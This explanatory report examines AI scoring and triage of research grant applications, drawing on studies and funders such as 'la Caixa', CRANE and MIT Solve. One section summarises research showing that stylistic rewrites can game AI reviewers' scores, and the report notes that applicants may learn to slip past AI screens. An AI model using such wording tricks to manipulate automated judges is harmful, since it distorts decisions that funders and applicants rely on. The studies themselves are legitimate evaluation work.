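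The two AI reviewers were not simply favouring their own company's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored proposals from an earlier Claude model lower than those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. *FundingClaw* likewise found that none of its three AI judges systematically favoured its own model's proposals. So a funder couldn't solve the problem by choosing a reviewing model that comes from a different company than the models its applicants use.

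The size of the preference is uncertain because there were only eight human-written proposals. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to proposals that students had developed with AI, while human reviewers saw essentially no difference.

Wording also affects AI scores. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having AI rewrite 120 machine learning papers in different styles, with the scientific content unchanged, and having five models review the results. Across all the models and prompts, emphasizing the evidence more raised scores by an average of 0.29 points, and making more cautious claims about novelty lowered them by an average of 0.35. The largest changes were a rise of 0.93 and a fall of 0.73, and the effect of a rewrite depended heavily on which model reviewed it. Telling the models to be strict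 lowered their scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't reliably make them less sensitive to style.

Grant applications may be even more vulnerable than papers to a scoring bias toward AI-written prose, because they describe work that nobody has done yet and leave more room for confident wording. A model that adds a point for AI-written prose moves some applicants ahead of others, whereas adding a point to every application would leave the ranking unchanged.

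### Why matching past panels is not proof of quality

Most of these tests measure whether a model agrees with people, who can be wrong in systematic ways. For example, Wennerås and Wold showed in 1997 that women applying for the Swedish fellowships had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. A model that reproduced those scores perfectly would also have reproduced the bias.

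Panels may also reward applications for resembling what they funded before. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) drew on confidential grant proposals from two American research universities. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*, proposals written with more help from AI were more similar to previously funded work and about 4 percentage points more likely to win NIH funding. The projects produced about 5% more publications, but these rarely became highly cited.

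Heavy AI users may differ from other researchers in ways that also affect their success, so AI-assisted writing may not have caused their higher success rate. But the pattern is still a problem for any test based on past awards, because a model that favoured familiar ideas could predict a panel's choices well, and the funder would mistake its conservatism for accuracy.

Human disagreement can also make a model look worse than it is. If two reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.24, even a model that perfectly predicted the average score across all possible reviewers would reach a correlation of only about 0.70 with the mean of three reviews, because the human scores are noisy. Gemma's 0.26 is still low compared with 0.70, but not as low as it looks compared with 1.

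### What happens when a whole panel moves

Suppose that an application has a true quality, and that each reviewer's own score equals this quality plus an error with variance σ². The AI score equals the quality plus an error with variance v. If every reviewer gives the AI score the same weight w, each reports

(1 − w) × own score + w × AI score

The panel then averages the scores of its n reviewers. If all the errors are independent, averaging divides the variance of the reviewers' own errors by n. It does nothing to the AI's error, because every reviewer has added the same one. The variance of the panel's error is therefore

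(1 − w)²σ² ÷ n + w²v

The table shows the result when the AI is exactly as accurate as one reviewer, with σ² and v both equal to 1. The last column gives the typical gap between reviewers' final scores, as a share of the gap without AI.

| Weight on the AI score (w) | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers | Visible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 83% |
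| 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

If the AI and each reviewer make independent errors with a variance of 1, a reviewer working alone does best by averaging her score with the AI's, which halves her error variance. But if all five reviewers on a panel do this, the error variance of the panel's average score rises from 0.20 to 0.30 because they all share the AI's error. Their scores also differ half as much, so the panel looks more reliable even though it is less accurate.

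The best shared weight is

best w = (σ² ÷ n) ÷ (σ² ÷ n + v)

and harm begins at twice that weight. For five reviewers and an equally accurate AI, the best weight is 1/6 and harm begins above 1/3. The figure of 1/6 makes intuitive sense, since the AI is then just a sixth reviewer whose opinion counts as much as anyone else's. When all five reviewers split the difference, this sixth reviewer gets half the votes.

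People in advice experiments commonly move about 30% of the way toward the advice, which is just within the safe range for this panel but would not be safe with a weaker model. We can roughly estimate how weak Gemma was from the British figures if we treat whatever reviewers agree on as quality. The correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers then means that quality accounts for about 24% of the variance in a reviewer's scores. It accounts for about 15% of the variance in Gemma's scores (0.19² ÷ 0.24). If we stretch Gemma's bunched scores to the reviewers' scale, their error variance is roughly twice that of a reviewer's scores.

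If the AI score's error variance is twice that of a single reviewer (v = 2), the best weight for a panel of five to give it falls to about 0.09, and any weight above 0.18 makes the panel less accurate than ignoring the score. If the panel moved 30% of the way toward the AI score, its error variance would rise from 0.20 to 0.28. A lone reviewer could still benefit from the same model, because her best weight would be one third.

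The formula assumes that the panel averages its scores without a discussion, which could correct an error or spread it. It also assumes that all reviewers move toward the AI score by the same amount. If they don't, the AI's error enters the panel score through their average w. Suppose σ² and v are again 1, and one of the five reviewers copies the AI score, as Reviewer B did with the leak sensor, while the other four ignore it. The panel's error variance stays at 0.20 because the AI has replaced one equally accurate reviewer. If three of the five reviewers copy it, the variance more than doubles, to 0.44.

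Raw AI scores as closely bunched as Gemma's would damage the ranking less than these figures imply, because they would pull every application towards roughly the same number and leave the order much as it was. If a funder converts the scores to ranks or spreads them out to help reviewers tell applications apart, it also increases the scores' influence on the order.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

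Reviewers' errors are probably correlated. All five reviewers may be too impressed by a famous laboratory, or may underrate an unfashionable method. The formula for averaging models also applies to people. If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the error variance of a five-person panel's average score is 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.44 times that of a single reviewer, compared with 0.20 times if their errors were independent.

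The panel then has more to gain from an outside opinion. If the AI is as accurate as one reviewer and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the best weight for its score rises from 1/6 to about 0.31, and using it makes the panel's score worse only when the weight exceeds about 0.61. Five reviewers who moved halfway toward the AI score would now improve the panel's score, reducing its error variance from 0.44 to 0.36.

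This works only if the AI doesn't share the reviewers' errors. If its errors also have a correlation of 0.3 with each reviewer's, it is equivalent to a sixth reviewer, and its best weight returns to 1/6. This could easily happen with a model that gives polished prose higher scores, as people do.

A funder can't find out which case applies by studying its reviewers' scores. Errors that everyone shares look exactly like agreement.

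### How two applications swap places

Near the funding line, a small weight can decide who gets the money. Suppose there is enough left for one more grant. Application A has a mean human score of 7.2 and an AI score of 6, while application B has a mean human score of 7.0 and an AI score of 8. If all the reviewers give the AI score a weight of w, the panel's averages become

A: 7.2 − 1.2w

B: 7.0 + 1.0w

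The two are equal when w = 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.09, and above that weight B wins the grant. At a typical weight of 0.3, B leads by 7.30 to 6.84. In general, two applications swap places when w exceeds one application's lead in the human scores divided by the sum of that lead and the other application's lead in the AI scores.

The swap may be correct, because a human lead of 0.2 points is weak evidence and B's AI lead of 2 points is large. If the AI is as accurate as one reviewer and the panel has five members with independent errors, the best weight for the AI score is 1/6 and B should win. If the AI's error variance is twice a reviewer's, the best weight is 1/11 and the two applications tie.

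Suppose that B's applicant wrote the proposal with AI, and that the model gave it an extra point for its style. Without that point, B's AI score would be 7, and the applications would not swap places until w passed 1/6. At any w between about 0.09 and 0.17, the extra point for style would alone determine who got the grant. No reviewer would have to change her score by more than about a fifth of a point on average.

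### Bunched scores in European fellowships

Such swaps become more likely when human scores bunch together near the funding line. This has happened in the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5% of proposals in the latest evaluation scored below the quality threshold of 70 out of 100, compared with about 20% in previous years.

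According to *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* in Science|Business, about 17,000 researchers applied for fellowships and 1,610 won them. The success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6% in a year, and some proposals with scores as high as 97 received no funding.

When a proposal scoring 97 can miss out on funding, the last funded places may depend on fractions of a point. If reviewers in such a competition put one proposal ahead by 0.2 points and the AI put the other ahead by 4, giving the AI score a weight of 0.05 would reverse the order. If the AI scores differed by only half a point, the weight would have to reach 0.29. The AI's influence on the ranking therefore depends as much on the spread of its scores as on the spread of the human ones.

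Bulla and Mikula link the bunching to the spread of language models, which let applicants produce polished proposals whatever their scientific substance. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis of 12 funders whose applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025.

AI-assisted writing may not be the only cause of the jump in the fellowships' scores. The score distribution was stable from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025, which the political scientist Kevin Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, calls open-and-shut evidence that the system has broken. But ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so AI-assisted writing alone doesn't explain why the scores stayed stable for two more years. Better models might account for the delay. The applicants also changed, since the European Commission attributes the surge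 to researchers based outside the EU, and some reviewers may have started using AI themselves. Whatever the cause, an AI score would affect the outcome more in this competition than in one where the scores are spread out.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The panel formula shows what could happen under simple assumptions, while experiments in other fields have measured how people perform with AI advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses the differences in standard deviations.

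People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but on average they did 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

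Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. For numerical scores, a simpler explanation is that reviewers always move the same fraction of the way to the AI score, however accurate it is. Suppose a reviewer has an error variance of 1 and always moves 30% of the way. If the AI's error variance is 2, hers falls to 0.67, which is better than either alone. If the AI's is 0.25, hers falls to 0.51, which is much better than before but still worse than the AI alone. The experiments show the same pattern.

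The British evidence suggests that funding is more like the bird task than the hotel reviews, because Gemma was slightly weaker than one reviewer and much weaker than the average of several. Combining Gemma's scores with reviewers' may therefore bring a gain, like the small one in Neotec. But most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed predate today's language models, and their results varied enormously. With a better model, funding could become more like the hotel reviews, where human involvement makes the scores less accurate.

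In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. As in funding, there was usually no definitive answer, so the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined judgment of five experienced specialists.

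The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards them but did not improve average accuracy. Accuracy rose when the AI was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. It also rose for radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and fell for those who were confident. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

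Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence even though both readings came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers show mathematically that the first mistake alone would still leave people better off with AI than without it, but the second can make them worse off.

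If a well-written summary raises both a funding reviewer's score and the AI score, she could easily take the AI score as confirmation of her own, although both are based on the same few paragraphs. Because the errors in the two scores overlap, the AI score deserves less weight than its accuracy alone would suggest.

Giving too little weight to a good AI might do less harm in funding than in radiology. A radiologist who does this loses accuracy on that patient. On a panel of five, the best weight to give the AI is much lower than it would be for one person working alone, so reviewers who seem too stubborn individually may be giving it about the right weight as a group.

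*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses the results of Vaccaro and colleagues and argues for experiments that help people learn to work with an AI, for example through feedback. Funding reviewers rarely get such feedback.

Other researchers would have people and AI work separately. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's information with their own correctly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The physician Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the radiology experiment, make a similar case in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Topol says that several recent studies did not show the synergy between physicians and generative AI that many had expected.

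A funder that copied this approach would use an AI model to decide some applications without a reviewer. The funder would first have to know which applications the model scores more accurately than people do, and that is hard to establish without a reliable measure of quality.

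## AI screening that decides which proposals humans read

Triage makes part of the decision before the panel begins, because the panel can choose only among the applications it receives. If a funder rejects every application with an AI score below 4, the leak sensor proposal is rejected with its score of 3 before Reviewer A or Reviewer B can open the annex. The AI score effectively has a weight of 1 for every application it removes, even if reviewers see no scores for the others.

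### How many applications the funder rejects

How much damage a weak model can do depends on how many applications the funder lets it remove. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI scores might help identify the weakest proposals for fast rejection, although their best model's scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. In the neutron-beam competitions that Ding and colleagues studied, the correlation was typically around 0.6.

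The table estimates how many applications a screen would remove, at each level of accuracy, from the tenth that human reviewers would rank highest. It assumes that the screen's scores and the reviewers' scores both follow a bell curve. The two columns use the removal rates of two funders described below, one of which removed 13% of its applications and the other half.

| Correlation between AI and human scores | Best applications lost when rejecting the lowest 13% | Best applications lost when rejecting the lowest half |
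|---|---|---|
| 0 (rejection at random) | 13% | 50% |
| 0.26 | 5% | 32% |
| 0.6 | under 1% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.26, the smaller cut removes about one in twenty of the best applications and the larger removes almost a third. Human rankings are unreliable too, so some of these "best" applications would have ranked highly by luck, though their applicants would still have won the grants.

### Three models and two readers at “la Caixa”

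The "la Caixa" Foundation's health programme funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal. It receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about 5 to 7% of them. Around 200 remote reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, and about 80 proposals go on to interviews. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the screening step the foundation has added before remote review.

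The foundation trained three small language models that classify text on the full texts of past proposals and the scores reviewers gave them. It left out personal and institutional details. Each model places a new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023 the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 and the top class scores above 6.19, so the middle class was only 0.65 points wide.

The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. If the models disagree, the proposal goes to full review. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read each flagged proposal, and either can send it to full review if they have a reasonable doubt. The foundation added this human step partly because European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions.

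A rejection therefore needs five votes, but the three models' votes are far from independent. All three learned from the same past reviews, and two are versions of the same underlying model. In a 2022 trial with 546 proposals, the published counts imply that each model put an average of 164 proposals (30%) in the bottom class. If their choices had been unrelated, all three would have put the same 15 or so proposals there, but they agreed on 116. Much of that agreement may reflect real weaknesses in the proposals, but models trained on the same scores can also learn the same mistakes.

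### What the human readers caught

The 2022 trial ran alongside ordinary review of every proposal, so the foundation could see how the proposals it would have screened out fared. The readers would have kept 30 of the 116 flagged proposals and removed the other 86. None of the 30 reached the interviews, but one of the 86 did and won a grant.

The models did well: about 80 of the 546 proposals reached interviews, so removing 86 at random would have eliminated about 13 of those, and the screen eliminated one. The readers did less well, because they rescued 30 proposals that the full review later rejected and confirmed the one rejection that turned out to be a mistake.

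The readers also looked at proposals that only one or two models had put in the bottom class, and at 13 that no model had. They would have discarded one of those 13, and it too won a grant. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest that readers have an incentive to agree with the algorithm because they must justify disagreeing. That could explain why they would have discarded the flagged proposal. It explains the unflagged one less well, although the readers knew that most of their pile had been flagged and may have expected all of it to be weak. Both projects looked very different from what usually succeeds in the programme, and a quick read may not be enough to recognise the merit of an unusual project, whether or not an algorithm has rejected it first.

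The foundation put the system into use in 2023. The models flagged 98 of 493 proposals for removal, and human readers restored 35 and confirmed the removal of 63. One of the restored proposals reached the interviews but did not win a grant. The readers overturned more than a third of the models' rejections, so they were not approving them automatically. However, the 63 removed proposals never went to review, so nobody can say how many of them deserved it.

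In a workshop after the trial, the readers asked what criteria the models used and were told that the models have none and only exploit statistical similarities with past proposals. The foundation warned that the models could therefore flag projects for being unusually innovative, and that recognising those was the readers' job. The readers also discussed whether they should know which proposals the models had flagged. The foundation wanted them to know, because otherwise they would have to review every proposal properly, which would remove the saving. It asked them to favour the applicant when in doubt, since sending a weak proposal to review does much less harm than discarding a good one.

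Retraining could make the models' mistakes permanent. The foundation plans to retrain the models every year and to count discarded proposals as examples of the bottom class, although no reviewer has scored them. If a project was wrongly rejected, the retrained models would be more likely to reject similar ones.

The models are also better suited to finding the worst proposals than the best. In 2020, proposals moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the remote review and the interview panel's ranking. Shuffling 12 proposals at random would move them by an average of 3.97 places. Among the proposals that reached interviews, the remote scores therefore barely predicted which ones the panel would prefer. Since the models learn from those scores, a funder would have very little basis for using the models to fast-track the strongest applications.

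When the paper appeared, rejected applicants could not contest the decision or resubmit. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call this their major concern and say the foundation must create a way to appeal. An appeal would help an applicant who could point to a factual mistake, such as a missed annex. It would be harder to use if the model had found only that the proposal statistically resembled past failures.

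### The cybersecurity network that started again

CRANE, the UKRI-funded network whose AI rejected half of its applications before any human read them, announced its competition in June 2026. It offered about £580,000 in total for short cybersecurity projects, with up to £50,000 for each. In the call document, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools in the "initial assessment" of proposals, but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and an award panel's members would make the final ranking decisions. The research topics it invited included how to avoid automation bias and maintain meaningful human control.

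Times Higher Education reported the AI rejections on 25 September. It later reported that CRANE had committed by 5 October to redoing the review for every applicant, including those the AI had passed.

The promise about the final ranking could be true and still be irrelevant to applicants whose proposals never reached the panel. The promise about accountable reviewers is harder to reconcile with what happened, because no reviewer could be held accountable for an application that no person had read. Applicants might also reasonably have taken "initial assessment" to mean an AI opinion that a person would look at.

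Each proposal would have taken little time to read. CRANE limited the largest proposals to 4,000 words and the smallest to 1,500, not counting budgets and letters. One person can read 4,000 words in about 17 minutes at a normal speed. A quick human check of every AI rejection, like the one at “la Caixa”, would have taken far less time than a second review of every application, though mistakes would still have been possible. CRANE had expected to announce results by 11 September and start projects from October, but in October it was beginning the review again.

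The new review could at least show how many of the AI's rejections were wrong, provided the reviewers don't know which applications it rejected. CRANE could then compare their verdicts with the AI's. If the reviewers do know, the rejections could influence them in the same way as any other low score.

### UKRI's own triage relies on staff

UKRI announced changes to its grant assessment in the month the CRANE story broke, including a test of triage. It says its own staff will do this triage, including any desk rejections (rejections without outside review). It lists AI-assisted assessment as a separate measure, beginning with the trial on past applications. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) also treats the two as separate initiatives.

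UKRI is nevertheless paying for research into AI triage. The project announced by KMi will test whether a model can pick out low-quality proposals, using past UKRI applications, including unfunded ones. UKRI's aim to cut processing times by at least half by 2031 adds pressure to use a faster system. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reports a target of 90 days for bids in which researchers propose their own topics.

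Past applications are good for testing a screen because they have all been through the full process, so researchers can see which good ones the model would have removed. The "la Caixa" trial had the same advantage. Both kinds of test may overstate how well the model works, though, because the applicants didn't know a model would read their applications. Once they know, some will learn how to get past it. If the funder rejects a fixed share of applications, each weak one that gets through this way causes another to be rejected.

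Staff triage has the same basic weakness as AI triage, since the panel never sees what staff reject. Staff can explain a decision and open an annex, but the experienced "la Caixa" readers still discarded two projects that later won grants. UKRI would need to check its staff's rejections as carefully as a model's.

### Why nobody notices false rejections

An AI screen can pass weak applications or reject strong ones, but a funder normally sees only the first kind of mistake. Reviewers give low scores to the weak applications that pass, but they never score the ones the screen rejects. A funder that judged its screen by the applications that passed could conclude that the screen was too lenient and make it stricter, without knowing that it had already rejected strong applications.

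Complaints are poor evidence of how often screening wrongly rejects a proposal. In a programme that funds one application in twenty, nearly everyone expects to lose, and an applicant whose project was wrongly rejected can't know that reviewers would have liked it. The number of rescues is not enough evidence either. The 35 rescues at “la Caixa” in 2023 show how often the readers disagreed with the models, but the 2022 trial suggests that readers can miss the proposal that matters even when they rescue many others.

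### Checking a random sample

A funder can find false rejections by sending a random sample of its rejected applications to full review. The sample has to be random because staff who choose which applications to recheck will tend to pick the ones that already seem doubtful. The reviewers should receive these applications mixed in with the others, with no sign that the screen rejected them.

Suppose a funder fully reviews 60 rejected applications and finds that none should have advanced. The false-rejection rate, the share of all rejected applications that full review would have advanced, could still be above zero, since the sample might have missed them. If the true rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen applications include no false rejections is

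(1 − p)ⁿ

At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 would include none only 4.6% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 4.9% for a sample of 60. Dividing 3 by the size of the sample gives nearly the same answer. If the funder found one false rejection among the 60, the limit would rise to about 7.7%. To bring it down to 1%, the funder would have to review about 300 applications and find none.

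The meaning of a 5% limit on mistakes depends on what counts as a mistake. In a competition that funds 5% of applications, a screen that rejected applications by lottery would remove a future grant winner only 5% of the time. If an audit counts only lost grants as mistakes and finds none in a sample of 60 rejected applications, it shows little more than that the screen is probably better than a lottery. If the audit counts every rejected application that would have reached an interview, and 15% of applications normally do, finding no mistakes in the same size sample is much stronger evidence that the screen is better than a lottery.

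The "la Caixa" trial illustrates the difference. It had one false rejection among 86, a rate of 1.2% with an upper limit of about 5.4%. That barely rules out that the screening did no better than a lottery at keeping proposals that would have won a grant, but easily rules it out for proposals that would have reached an interview.

Even a perfect screen would probably fail an audit now and then, because reviewers disagree so much that some weak applications will get good scores by chance. The funder would count these as false rejections. It could estimate how many were due to chance by giving some of these applications to a second, independent set of reviewers.

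### What the saved time costs

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications, has money for 100, and uses an AI to reject 500. If reviewers audit 60 of the rejected applications, the funder still avoids 440 full reviews. Even if the audit finds no applications that would have won grants, there could be up to 22 among the 500 rejections, equal to more than a fifth of all the grants. If the AI rejected only 130 applications and an audit of 60 again found none, there could be no more than four, but the funder would avoid only 70 reviews.

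Audits are harder to justify in small programmes. “La Caixa” removed 63 proposals in 2023, so auditing 60 of them would have used up almost all of the saving. If it had audited 30 and found no mistakes, up to four of the 63 could still have been false rejections. A small funder might do better to repeat the hidden trial every few years, especially after retraining its models, or to combine audits from several years if the models haven't changed much.

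The money saved at "la Caixa" was probably modest too. Selection costs about 3% of the programme's funding, or roughly €750,000 of the €25 million it awarded in 2023. Removing 13% of the proposals could have saved at most about €100,000, before subtracting the cost of the models and the readers. Some of the readers questioned whether the exercise was worthwhile at this scale. The foundation replied that any reduction in its reviewers' workload helps, and that larger programmes could gain more from the same method.

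The funder also loses less than the value of a wrongly rejected project, because the money goes to another applicant. If the next project on the list is nearly as good, science loses little. This argument for triage is strong only if the mistakes fall at random. At “la Caixa”, however, both projects that the readers wrongly discarded were unlike the programme's usual winners, and its models learn from what reviewers liked before. A screen that repeatedly removes unusual projects would change the kind of research the programme funds, even if its false-rejection rate stayed low. A funder worried about this could audit extra cases from the rejected applications that least resemble its past winners, and report those results separately from the random sample's.

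## Uncertainty flags and attention cues

Audits find false rejections after screening ends. A funder might prevent some of them by having people look harder at the applications where the model seems least reliable. An uncertainty flag marks an item on which the model's output is unreliable or its runs disagree. An attention cue is anything meant to make a reviewer look harder, such as a highlighted sentence, a warning or a planted test item. Both help only if they lead reviewers to the model's mistakes, and they can do harm if reviewers stop checking everything else.

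### Where a flag comes from

The simplest way to get a flag is to ask the model for a confidence percentage along with its score. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes two other common methods. One uses the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote, and the other compares several responses to the same or similar prompts.

A funder might need more runs than expected to find disagreement between them. If a model recommends rejecting an application in 80% of its runs and passing it in the other 20%, two runs will disagree only 32% of the time, and five runs will include at least one disagreement 67% of the time. Comparing different models, as "la Caixa" does, can also expose a mistake that one model makes on every run, unless the others make it too.

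A funder can also flag scores close to a cutoff. With the 75% threshold from the MIT Solve experiment, for example, it might flag an application at 73% but not one at 20%. The flag means that a small change in the score would reverse the recommendation, not that the model has misread anything.

The leak sensor application might not trigger any of these flags. If the model misses the annex on every run, it may give the application a 3 each time, well below the cutoff and with high stated confidence.

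### Whether a stated percentage is a probability

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 50 recommendations a confidence of 90% and another 50 a confidence of 60%. It is calibrated if 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. If only 35 of the first group are right, the model is overconfident, and a funder should read its 90% as 70%.

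Calibration alone doesn't make a flag useful. If a model is right three quarters of the time and attaches 75% confidence to every recommendation, it is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers can't use its percentages to decide which recommendations to check.

A language model produces a confidence percentage the way it produces other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, without having to count how often it was right about similar applications. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models often remain overconfident even when wrong.

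A word probability is the probability that the model will choose that word, not that the sentence is true. A model writing "the application lacks field data" might give "lacks" a low probability because "has no" would fit just as well. It could also give a high probability to every word of a false sentence.

Calibration is also hard for funders to check, because they need a right answer to compare the model's predictions with. A funder can test whether applications that the model gives a 70% chance of passing human screening do pass 70% of the time, but that only shows how well the model predicts screeners' decisions.

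### MIT Solve's three-way tool

After its experiment, MIT Solve used an AI tool in its real competitions. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, the tool gave each application a "passing probability" and sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decided only the applications marked "To Review". MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the organisation received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand, and that the tool halved the screening time. Screening by hand would have taken about four minutes per application. If the applications all took about equally long, the tool must have decided roughly half of them by itself.

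Staff rejected most of the "to review" applications: 73% in health, 72% in learning, 65% in climate and 59% in economic prosperity. Only 3% of the group became semifinalists, and under 1% became finalists or winners. MIT Solve may therefore adjust the thresholds so that the tool rejects more weak applications automatically.

The 3% figure is weaker support for that than it seems. In a group of 1,400 applications, 3% would be 42 semifinalists. Stricter thresholds would be safe only if the tool had given those 42 higher probabilities than the rest. The applications that staff advanced did have higher probabilities on average, but a few good applications could still have had low probabilities. If staff could see the probabilities as they decided, anchoring may also explain some of the agreement.

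MIT Solve also audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed without staff review. People agreed with 70 of those decisions. Of the other ten applications, the tool had passed eight that people would have failed, and had failed two. On a second look, reviewers decided that the tool had been right to fail one of the two and wrong to fail the other, though they didn't think the latter would have reached the semifinals. One false rejection is a good result, but if only half of the 80 were rejections, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 11%.

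The tool was worse at giving reasons. In 53% of cases where both the tool and the reviewers failed an application, the reviewers thought at least one of the tool's reasons was wrong. They judged 63% of its written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. The wrong reasons mostly concerned whether the project fitted the competition's theme and how it used technology, which MIT Solve's screeners consider objective questions. Yet *The Future of Grant-Making*, an earlier MIT Solve article by Wagh and Hanna, had reported that AI was most reliable on objective criteria. A passing probability can't show when the tool has reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, and MIT Solve says it is not ready to use the rationales as feedback.

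### Confidence displays and hedged wording

MIT Solve used its probabilities to choose which applications people would see. In most experiments, people decide every case, and the flag is only meant to help them judge how far to trust the machine.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 72 people to use census details, such as age and occupation, to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, participants chose between their own answer and a statistical model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The model was well calibrated, so these numbers were accurate.

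Participants who saw the model's confidence figures chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them followed it about equally often at every level. But the final answers of those who saw the figures were no more accurate. When the model's confidence was low, the case was usually hard for people too, and their own answers were no better than the model's. When it was high, most people had already reached the same answer.

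A reviewer could have the same problem with a flagged application. If the plan is so vague that the model scores it differently on every run, she may not know how to judge it either. She is better placed if she can find something the model missed, such as the annex. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants such an advantage by telling them each person's marital status and hiding it from the model. This did not significantly change the effect of the confidence figures, perhaps because the model was almost as accurate without that attribute.

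Confidence figures may also matter less than a model's general reputation. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which they had minimal effect on trust, while the model's stated and observed accuracy had more. It also cites work in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. Exaggerating confidence can help when people give good advice too little weight, but a funder that did this would be misleading its own reviewers.

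Wording can have a much larger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The figures are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but the range is very wide. "Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing, so an arbitrary choice of words by a model could greatly change a reader's behaviour. The paper also found that language models tend not to express uncertainty.

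Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges affected people who were using a language model's answers. According to Villavicencio and colleagues' summary, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. A funder could easily have its model write in the first person, but the hedge will help only if it appears more often on wrong scores than on right ones.

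### Disclaimers and highlighted passages

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of making people more careful with GPT-4o's advice. The researchers gave 400 people two logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in the jars. Participants answered, saw advice chosen at random from good and bad versions, and answered again.

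One group saw the advice with a standard disclaimer asking them to verify it. Another saw it with uncertain words highlighted, in strong red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A third group saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The control group saw ordinary advice.

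The table shows what happened on the logic questions when someone's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Followed advice that did not help (over-reliance) | Rejected advice that would have helped (under-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% |
| Answer left out | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 percentage points but raised under-reliance by 14, though the increase was not statistically significant. If both figures are right, highlighting does more harm than good when the model's advice would help in more than 56% of the cases where a person disagrees with it. In the experiment, the advice would have helped in about half of those cases, but a funder would presumably use a model only if its advice was better than that.

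Of the three, only the disclaimer improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. This benefit may not last, because people can learn to ignore a warning that is always there, a problem Bo and colleagues call alarm fatigue. Their participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, whereas a grant reviewer might see it on every application for weeks.

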